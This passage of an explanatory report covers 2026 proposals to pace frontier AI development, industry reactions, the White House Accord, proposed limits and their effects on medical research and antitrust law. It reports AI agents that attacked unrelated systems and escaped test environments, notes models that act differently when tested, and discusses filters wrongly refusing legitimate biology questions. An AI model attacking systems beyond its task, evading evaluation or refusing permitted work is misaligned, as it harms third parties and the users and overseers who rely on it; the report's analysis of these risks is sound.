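# AI-company leaders' calls to slow AI progress, and the argument that a slowdown would hold back medical research

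## What have AI-company leaders called for, and what prompted them?

In September 2026 the heads of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) said publicly that it should improve more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most detailed plan in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours. None of them proposed to stop building AI. Other technology executives objected, as did David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI. Some critics warned that slower progress would delay new medicines.

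### Frontier models, training and pacing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and suggest a diagnosis. Biologists also use specialised models, which do one kind of job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Only a few companies make frontier models, including OpenAI (whose models run ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google.

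To train a model, a company uses thousands of chips to process enormous amounts of text and then practice tasks, adjusting billions of the model's internal numbers until it does well. This can take months. The numbers then stay fixed, and the company runs copies of the finished model for its customers. A slowdown in training would therefore delay the next model, but hospitals and laboratories could keep using the AI they already have. Increasingly, people use models as agents. They give the model a goal, and it works through many steps on its own, writing programs and operating other software, sometimes as one of a large group of copies.

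Making an AI model mostly involves writing software and running experiments, and AI has become good at both. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building the next, stronger AI systems. A better model speeds up the research that yields a still better one, so new generations may come closer together, while the people who have to test each generation work little faster than before. This can range from engineers letting a model write their code to AI systems running the whole cycle without people, which would be the extreme case.

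A pause is a halt to training or developing more capable models for some period. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models improve, without stopping work on them. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he expects progress to still feel fast. Pacing is much harder for outsiders to verify than a pause, because they can tell, at least roughly, whether a company has stopped training, but not so easily whether it is going slower than it otherwise would have.

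### From the 2023 letter to the employees' statement

Calls for a halt are older than the present dispute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, but the laboratories kept training. Amodei still thinks a slowdown "made little sense back then", because researchers would have had no good use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or serious cyberattacks, so there was little dangerous behaviour to study. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

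In January 2026, Amodei (2026) still argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He wanted companies to act voluntarily and governments to act sparingly, since regulation can destroy economic value, can backfire, and coerces people who doubt the risks and might turn out to be right. The journalist Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more worth reading than the warnings. Amodei saw a decent chance that much stronger action would one day be justified, but only on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". That standard is useful for judging what he wrote eight months later.

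On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The list of signatories later grew to 1,171, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories wanted a way to slow down in case they needed it, but Stan stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

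They make a collective-action argument. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. But a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. So everyone may keep going even if they would all prefer to slow down, and the signatories thought the world lacked the tools to prevent this. In a personal comment beneath *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI likened the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that no single participant is willing to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed, but wanted laboratories to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. How much the companies could do without the government became a main point of dispute in September.

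### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, now call the attacks an incident. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an investigation on 26 August. No one was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal.

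Other companies besides OpenAI also reported incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed a testing incident, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a dire public warning about the threat to humanity. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the executives' sudden consensus came directly after that resignation.

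### Amodei's two reasons

The September essay rests its change of course on the speed of AI research and on the Hugging Face incident.

Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building AI. He warns that this process, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces. He cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of what is happening in their own laboratories. The companies are the best available sources on this, but they sell AI and so have reasons to describe their research as moving very fast. Outsiders have had few ways to check these accounts, which is part of the case for putting independent evaluators inside the companies.

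Amodei worries less about the incident itself than about what a stronger swarm might do. Within six to twelve months, he fears, a more capable swarm that ignored its instructions in the same way could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attacks are documented, but the botnet forecast assumes that capabilities will grow quickly while alignment, the work of making a model's actions match human values and intentions, improves little. Someone who expects alignment or computer security to keep up will find the incident much less alarming. Amodei argues that they will keep up only if companies allow time for that work.

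It is not yet clear whether this met the standard he had set in January. The summer's incidents were more concrete than most of what anyone could have cited then, because agents had attacked outsiders' systems. Whether the danger was also imminent depends on whether the six-to-twelve-month forecast is right, which nobody can check yet.

Amodei also addressed his own objection to the 2023 letter, that researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes right and wrong. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. To gain that time, he proposes embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with access like an employee's); coordination among companies in democratic countries, though some forms of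 it would need the government's help to be legal; and agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

The three endorsements arrived as short posts on X, and they differ in how much they commit their authors to.

Musk reposted the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right", without mentioning any specific part of the plan. Musk's name was on the 2023 letter, but Berkowitz treats the repost as the day's biggest surprise because Musk had supposedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Musk suggested in an interview with *The Economist* that summer that competitors get a week or two to examine each new model. He argued that they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to keep one another honest.

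Altman went furthest, writing the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but, according to ABC News, said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or for an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

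Altman was more guarded about speed itself. He said AI progress would stay rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and monitoring take time and money. The slower pace would be a by-product of doing safety work properly, with no target rate of progress. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had made a somewhat stronger statement for OpenAI. Huamani quotes him as promising to advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

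"The details need working through, but the direction is correct," Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening. Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry supervises brokers. The body would develop ways of assessing models and test them in areas that bear on national security. He thought the AI industry would probably have to fund it, to pay for good staff and the computing power for large-scale tests.

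The three men agreed with Amodei that AI progress should slow down, and Altman agreed to one specific measure. None of them said in their posts how much slower progress should be. Berkowitz noticed this the next morning and wondered whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

### Who disagreed, and why

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company already faces significant liability if its models cause harm. In a post that Huamani quotes, he wrote that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than it can train safely, and can do this without the others. This directly contradicts the collective-action argument that Meta's own chief scientist had signed in July. Zuckerberg has a point about harms that a court can trace to a single company and that the company can afford to pay for. Liability protects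 much less against a catastrophe that would bankrupt whoever caused it, which is the kind Amodei has in mind.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar argument, saying that market forces suffice and "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations". He thinks a company should hold a product back until it is confident that customers will want it. Nvidia sells the chips on which other companies train their models, so it stands to lose from any agreement to train less.

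Microsoft's leaders fell in between. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the process and wanted other countries and academic researchers involved. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of building advanced AI safely but criticized Anthropic for treating Claude as if it resembled a person, which he believes makes the risks worse.

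Sacks objected that if American companies slow down, Chinese rivals with no such scruples will catch up, the argument that carries most weight in Washington. Berkowitz reports that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they refused, Sacks wrote, people would know that "this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established firms to shape the rules in their own favour. Amodei concedes much of the argument about China. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones, and that slowing further would endanger national security. The dare is harder to answer, because a company can always slow its own work. ABC News also notes this, but lists the pressures against slowing down: competition at home and abroad, a White House that does not want to lose the American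 lead over China, and the prospect of record share sales.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is likely to lead to bad outcomes, but asks whether the industry should police it. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might suit a company in the lead. That is a reason to want someone other than the companies to set and check the pace, even if Amodei's concern is real, as Karpf is willing to grant.

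In a Reuters/Ipsos public opinion poll of 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said that it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). As reported, the question about speed did not mention any drawback of slowing down, medical or otherwise.

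### The White House Accord of 29 September

Trump pushed back against the calls at first. His government first responded formally on 29 September, when he and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

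According to Mascellino, the companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its frontier models during training and deployment, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and the company fixes any problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers. The companies also promised to try to keep their models from hacking into systems, clearly in response to the summer's incidents, and to meet regularly to establish common safety standards.

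None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may improve its models. That is presumably why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign alongside Amodei two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. An outside auditor under the accord is also a weaker check than the embedded evaluator Amodei proposed, who would work inside the company day to day and watch the training process as well as the finished model.

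The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows for the measures to become law later. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke the same day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation the official American response to the summer's failures. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as a success in itself and praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

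### The second essay, and the position in December

Two months later Amodei called for legislation. In September he had wanted companies to agree on speed limits among themselves, with the government's help, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), posted on 30 November, he wants Congress to write the limits into law. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He repeats that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

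Early reactions were mixed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI as wanting to pace as well, but he criticizes Amodei's essays for opening with AI's great potential and for asserting that things can go well more than they argue for it. The second essay begins with Amodei's start in biology and his hope of finding treatments for major diseases, a hope that opponents of a slowdown also appeal to.

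As of early December 2026, companies' commitments are mostly about inspection. In September, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same, and Amodei reports that it has begun working with them. Altman has said that OpenAI will follow. All six signatories of the accord have promised internal controls and outside audits, but they can withdraw from that promise without legal penalty. OpenAI also temporarily paused some of its own training in August and again in September, but those pauses did not bind its competitors.

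Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. This falls well short of the employees' July request for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI progress.

All the measures that would require rivals to slow down together are still only proposals. Amodei's five-part law is an early outline addressed to Congress. The government would have to grant the antitrust exemption that some executives want, and Beijing would have to agree to any limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement that also covered China. ABC News reports that Amodei ranks such a limit as the hardest of the international agreements to reach, harder than shared testing of models before release or a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.

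## What would the proposed limits restrict, and what would they leave alone?

Almost all the proposed limits apply to the companies that build frontier models, and the most detailed one covers only their use of AI to build stronger AI. A hospital running a drug trial or a laboratory working with a model it can already buy would notice little change. Anyone waiting for a stronger general-purpose model would have to wait longer. Anthropic's current voluntary practice might add a few weeks, while the plan that some of Amodei's critics prefer would add many years.

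### The three steps of the September plan

The first step in Amodei's September plan is to embed evaluators, for example from METR, in AI companies. They would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge alignment. This would not slow the company down, but it would make other promises checkable. Someone who can read a company's internal records has a fair chance of finding out how it divided up its chips, or whether an unreleased model wrote most of the code for the next one. Nobody can tell either from a released model.

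Placing outside evaluators inside an AI company has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator working at Anthropic by invitation can report a broken promise but cannot punish the company for it. The company may also control how much the public learns. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because the company used its own AI for research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought important, citing commercial sensitivity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026), a Chinese news story based on TechCrunch's reporting.

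The slowdown itself would come in the second step, when frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". It is hard to say what such a limit should measure. Two months after the first essay, Leicht, who is sympathetic to pacing, wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it.

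A limit could apply to what a model can do, to the compute used to train it, or to AI-run AI research. Capability is closest to what people fear. *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. But testers can underestimate a model, especially one that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is much easier to measure, but it is a poorer guide to danger because better methods keep getting more out of the same chips. A limit on AI-run AI research would directly restrict the feedback loop that worries Amodei most, but someone would have to decide which work counts as AI-run when engineers use AI for nearly everything.

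In the third step, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Checking compliance would be even harder, since each side would want proof about data centres on the other's territory. Amodei does not insist on taking the steps in order. Meanwhile, he wants the United States to keep its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

### What the November principles add

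By November Amodei wanted Congress to turn much of this into law. Three of his five principles, which cover risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, would mainly produce information. Anthropic had long backed risk assessments for models that a company sells. The November outline, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would require them earlier, whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. That would close a large gap, because a company can use its best model for AI research well before any customer sees it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would also examine frontier models, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents.

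Amodei would also let the government block a model's training or deployment, including its use inside the company, if the model reaches certain capability thresholds and the safety measures have not kept up. He wants a well-defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any process can remove the contested judgement calls, given how immature the science of risk assessment is.

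His colleague Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is more sceptical of relying on such blocks. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore be judging confusing documents under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and their approval might only protect a company from criticism while it carries on as before. Westover also thinks a block at the threshold may come too late, like braking only near the edge of a cliff. A company with poor security could do harm without deploying anything, if someone stole its methods.

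These are strong objections to a law that relied on blocking alone. Amodei's outline has other parts, and some of them also answer Karpf's complaint about penalties. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that companies that obey the new law should still be open to lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause, and that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. To answer the objection that blocking comes too late, he proposes a limit that would apply to every big advance, whether or not a regulator has judged the model dangerous.

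### The waiting period

Amodei does not object to milder forms of recursive self-improvement, such as using models to write code that filters training data, which AI companies have done for years. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", the extreme form in which AI builds its own successors without people. AI cannot yet do this, but he thinks it may be able to soon.

To draw a line between the two, he proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote him comparing the wait to part of a nuclear reactor, "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

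A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because research continues in the meantime with the best older model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model would need 120 days to produce the next one, and that the new model works twice as fast. Without a wait, the job takes 60 days. With a 60-day wait, the older model does half the job during the wait and the new one finishes the rest in 30 days, for a total of 90 days and a delay of 30. In general, a wait of *w* days delays each generation by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is how many times faster the new model makes the research, as long as the older model could not have finished the job within the wait. If the new model speeds research up by only a fifth, a 60-day wait causes a ten-day delay. The wait therefore has little effect while AI adds little to AI research and a larger effect as AI takes over the work,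 which is roughly how such a limit should work. The delays add up from one generation to the next.

Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. If AI speeds up research less than it does in that model, the wait would cause an even shorter delay, but there would also be less runaway progress to restrain.

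Anthropic's own commitment is smaller. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models' capabilities. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar work by about four, if the company kept it up throughout. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer close to worthless and compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near a precipice. Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch that 60 to 90 days would not contain the risk either, because the industry could still come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

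Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. 凤凰网 reports that no particular incident prompted this. The company moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is building tightly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. In Lifland's model, dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later as a result, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The security work may still be valuable, but it has little to do with the pace of progress.

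### A year or two, or many years

By the estimates above, the waiting period would provide a few months of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The rest would have to come from a longer wait, regulators blocking models, or coordination between companies.

Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI's help on the safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long requires an international agreement. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China's leaders seemed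 determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

Amodei rejects a pause and would restrain China by other means. Mowshowitz lists three bills that the November essay supports for this purpose, including the Chip Security Act. Amodei and Lifland agree that America's lead limits how much it can slow down alone. They differ mainly on how hard alignment is. If a year or two of studying current models would largely solve it, the lead may be long enough, and a treaty would be helpful but not essential. A domestic slowdown would only delay the problem if alignment takes ten years. Neither side has a measurement that settles this, and nobody knows whether Beijing would see an American pause as a sign of good faith or a chance to catch up.

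The AI Futures Project also has a domestic proposal that relies less on judgement about safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would require each company to disclose how it divides its computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and cap the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's worked example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year, which they regard as time to arrange something more durable.

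The table sets the main limits side by side. The last column is inferred from how each limit works.

| Limit | What it acts on | Who would check | How a company or country could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly; they make other limits checkable | An outside body such as METR | Keep some work out of their sight, or redact their findings |
| Power to block training or deployment | Capability, weighed against safety measures | A government agency, with licensed testers | Understate what a model can do, or overstate its safeguards |
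| 60-to-90-day wait | AI-run AI research | Evaluators inside the company; an agency could extend the wait | Make many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" stronger; describe AI research as product work |
| Cap on compute for capabilities research | Computing power | An auditor who verifies the company's disclosures | Book capabilities research as customer service or safety work; find methods that need less compute |
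| International agreement | Whatever the governments choose | The governments themselves | Train models in undeclared data centres |

### Which medical work the limits would reach

A biologist who uses a released model to read papers, write analysis code or suggest experiments could keep using it under any of these plans. The waiting period, as Amodei words it, restricts only the use of a new model to improve the next frontier model. A company that had met the testing requirements could therefore give a new model to cancer researchers for drug design the same week it finished training. Neither Amodei nor his critics discuss this case, but it follows from the wording. The compute cap might help such users. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises to more than two and a half times its previous level, which should make access cheaper or more plentiful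 if the company's total computing power stays the same.

One proposal could take away a model that a laboratory already uses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to have a model's release blocked "or reversed" if the model fails high standards of safety. The aim would be safety rather than a slowdown, but researchers who had built the model into their work would still lose it.

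The limits would mostly not apply to specialised biology models. The testing proposed in the same earlier essay would be mandatory only above a compute threshold, and the November duties apply to frontier models. A model that predicts protein structures usually takes far less computing power to train than a general-purpose one, so a university or small company could go on building such models freely. It is less clear what would happen if a frontier company trained one. An auditor enforcing a cap would have to decide whether a protein model counts as capabilities research, which depends on how that term is defined, and the published summary of the proposal does not settle the question.

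None of the limits touches clinical trials, which Amodei wants to speed up. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and fears that a surge of AI-designed candidates would overwhelm it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, or to accept "synthetic control arms", which are comparison groups built from data so that a trial can recruit fewer patients. For applications such as medicine, he worries more that regulators will be too slow than that they will miss a danger, which is not his view of regulating AI itself.

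Large teams of agents are a harder case. If a research institute set a thousand copies of a released model to work on Alzheimer's disease, it would be an ordinary customer, and the proposals don't limit how many copies a customer may run. If a frontier company did the same with an unreleased model, it would first have to complete a risk assessment, because that requirement applies as soon as internal use begins. The waiting period would not apply so long as the agents stuck to biology. But they might not, since agents working on a scientific problem often write their own tools and train small models along the way, and a better training method found during drug research would work just as well on the next frontier model. Evaluators would have good reason to watch such a project closely. A medical task does not guarantee harmless behaviour, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked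 targets that had nothing to do with their task.

Every plan would postpone stronger general models, so each would affect anyone waiting for one. The size of the effect varies widely, from Anthropic's 14-day rule, to a cap that might delay a model by a year, to the many years that Lifland wants. A critic who says that "pacing" will delay cures has to specify which plan they mean and show that the cure depends on a stronger general model, not on a better specialised one or a faster trial.

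### Could medicine have an exemption?

These plans spare most medical work because of what they target. Legislators could go further and exempt medicine explicitly, but that would be difficult because the same biological capabilities can be used to design drugs or weapons. Information from a model about how a virus enters human cells can help one person design a vaccine, and could help another make the virus spread more easily. Amodei would test frontier models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The models most useful to medicine are therefore also the most likely to fail the biological weapons test.

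Small models can also be dangerous. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reported that they had changed their drug-design software to reward molecules it predicted to be toxic instead of penalising them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted to be deadlier. Nobody made any of the new substances, which is much harder than proposing them, and this was chemistry rather than biology. But the software was a modest, specialised tool that would fall below any threshold designed for frontier models.

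President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, which put it above the biological threshold but far below the general one. A single high threshold would exempt specialised models, including the few dangerous ones. A second, lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also more ordinary academic work. That burden may be tolerable if developers only have to report their models, but it would be much heavier if they had to wait for approval.

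A company or regulator could also offer vetted access, checking who researchers are and what they work on before letting them use capabilities that it withholds from the public. A regulator that thought a model too risky for general sale might still allow it in approved laboratories that keep records of its use. Larger institutions would probably get through the paperwork more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country. Vetting can also fail. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Vetted access could reduce the harm to medical research from blocking an existing model, but it would do little about the harm from slowing the development of new ones, because researchers can't use a model that nobody has trained.

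Governments could also reserve computing power for science. Larsen and Dean do not propose this, but the audits they do propose would make it fairly easy to add. Companies would already be reporting where their compute goes, so a rule could direct part of what the cap frees towards biomedical research. This would work well for running existing models and for training specialised ones. With general models it would create a loophole, because training that improves a model's reasoning about biology may well improve its reasoning about AI research too. A company could label a huge training run medical and end up with a stronger model for every purpose. An exemption for medical *use* of models is therefore much easier to police than one for training general models with a medical aim.

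### Safeguards that already exist

Biologists already face some AI restrictions that are unrelated to the pace of development. Companies use filters, often smaller models, to check each request and answer for content that could help someone make weapons. If a filter flags something, the system may refuse or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic switched on such filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, more than a year before Amodei called for slower progress, and it would need them at any speed of development. A researcher whose harmless question about a toxin is blocked has a legitimate complaint about the filter, but that complaint is separate from the proposed slowdown.

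When Anthropic's researchers tested an improved version of these filters in early 2025, it raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to answer by about 24%. The first figure is an average over everyone who used Claude, most of whom never ask about pathogens. Virologists and toxicologists ask questions that resemble the forbidden ones every day, so their rate of wrongful refusals is presumably much higher, though the average doesn't show by how much.

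Pacing could make models refuse legitimate biology questions less often or more often. With more time between models, companies could train filters that better distinguish vaccine research from weapons work, and could set up vetted access before release rather than after users complain. But a law that lets regulators block a model for weak biological safeguards also gives the company a reason to make the model refuse too much, because regulators will notice one dangerous answer sooner than many unhelpful ones. To protect medical research, legislators could require testers to measure wrongful refusals of legitimate biology questions as well as dangerous answers.

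## Why would rivals need an antitrust exemption to slow down together?

An AI company is free to slow its own work, but two companies that promise each other to slow down may be breaking American antitrust law. The Supreme Court has refused to accept public safety as an excuse for agreements not to compete. Companies can probably share warnings about attacks and use a common safety test without an exemption, but an agreement to improve their models more slowly carries much more legal risk.

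### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, outlaws any agreement between separate parties that is "in restraint of trade". Judges have read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, because a literal reading would cover most of commerce. For example, a baker who sells his shop and promises not to open another nearby has restrained trade, but English courts enforced such promises long before the Act because nobody would pay much for the shop without one. Judges use two methods to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

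Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without asking why the companies made them. These normally include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, which means studying the industry and weighing the agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. The choice of rule often decides the case, because defendants usually win under the rule of reason but can do little under the per se rule except deny that they agreed.

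An agreement to improve products more slowly is suspect under antitrust law because AI companies compete in large part by improving their products. "Every week you see one lab's model leapfrogging the other," the White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch said in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He meant it as a reason for antitrust officials to leave the industry alone. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, subscribers would get less improvement for the same price and could not avoid this by switching between them. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output and condemn it per se. A joint slowdown is milder because work continues, but competitors who agree to reduce output only slightly are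 still acting as a cartel.

Judges sometimes hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement outright. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some limits. No court has ruled on a joint slowdown of AI, so companies could ask for the same treatment. But the comparison is weak because OpenAI does not need Google's agreement to make a product.

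Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only where there is an agreement. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI sees this and decides to do the same, neither has violated it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) places this at the safe end of a range of legal risk. At the other end, companies sign a contract to stop work whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. To be effective, such a contract would need commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

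The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the Act, and the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private customers can also sue, and customers who win receive three times their losses. A sympathetic administration can promise not to sue, but that promise wouldn't prevent lawsuits by subscribers or by states such as California.

### Safety as a defence

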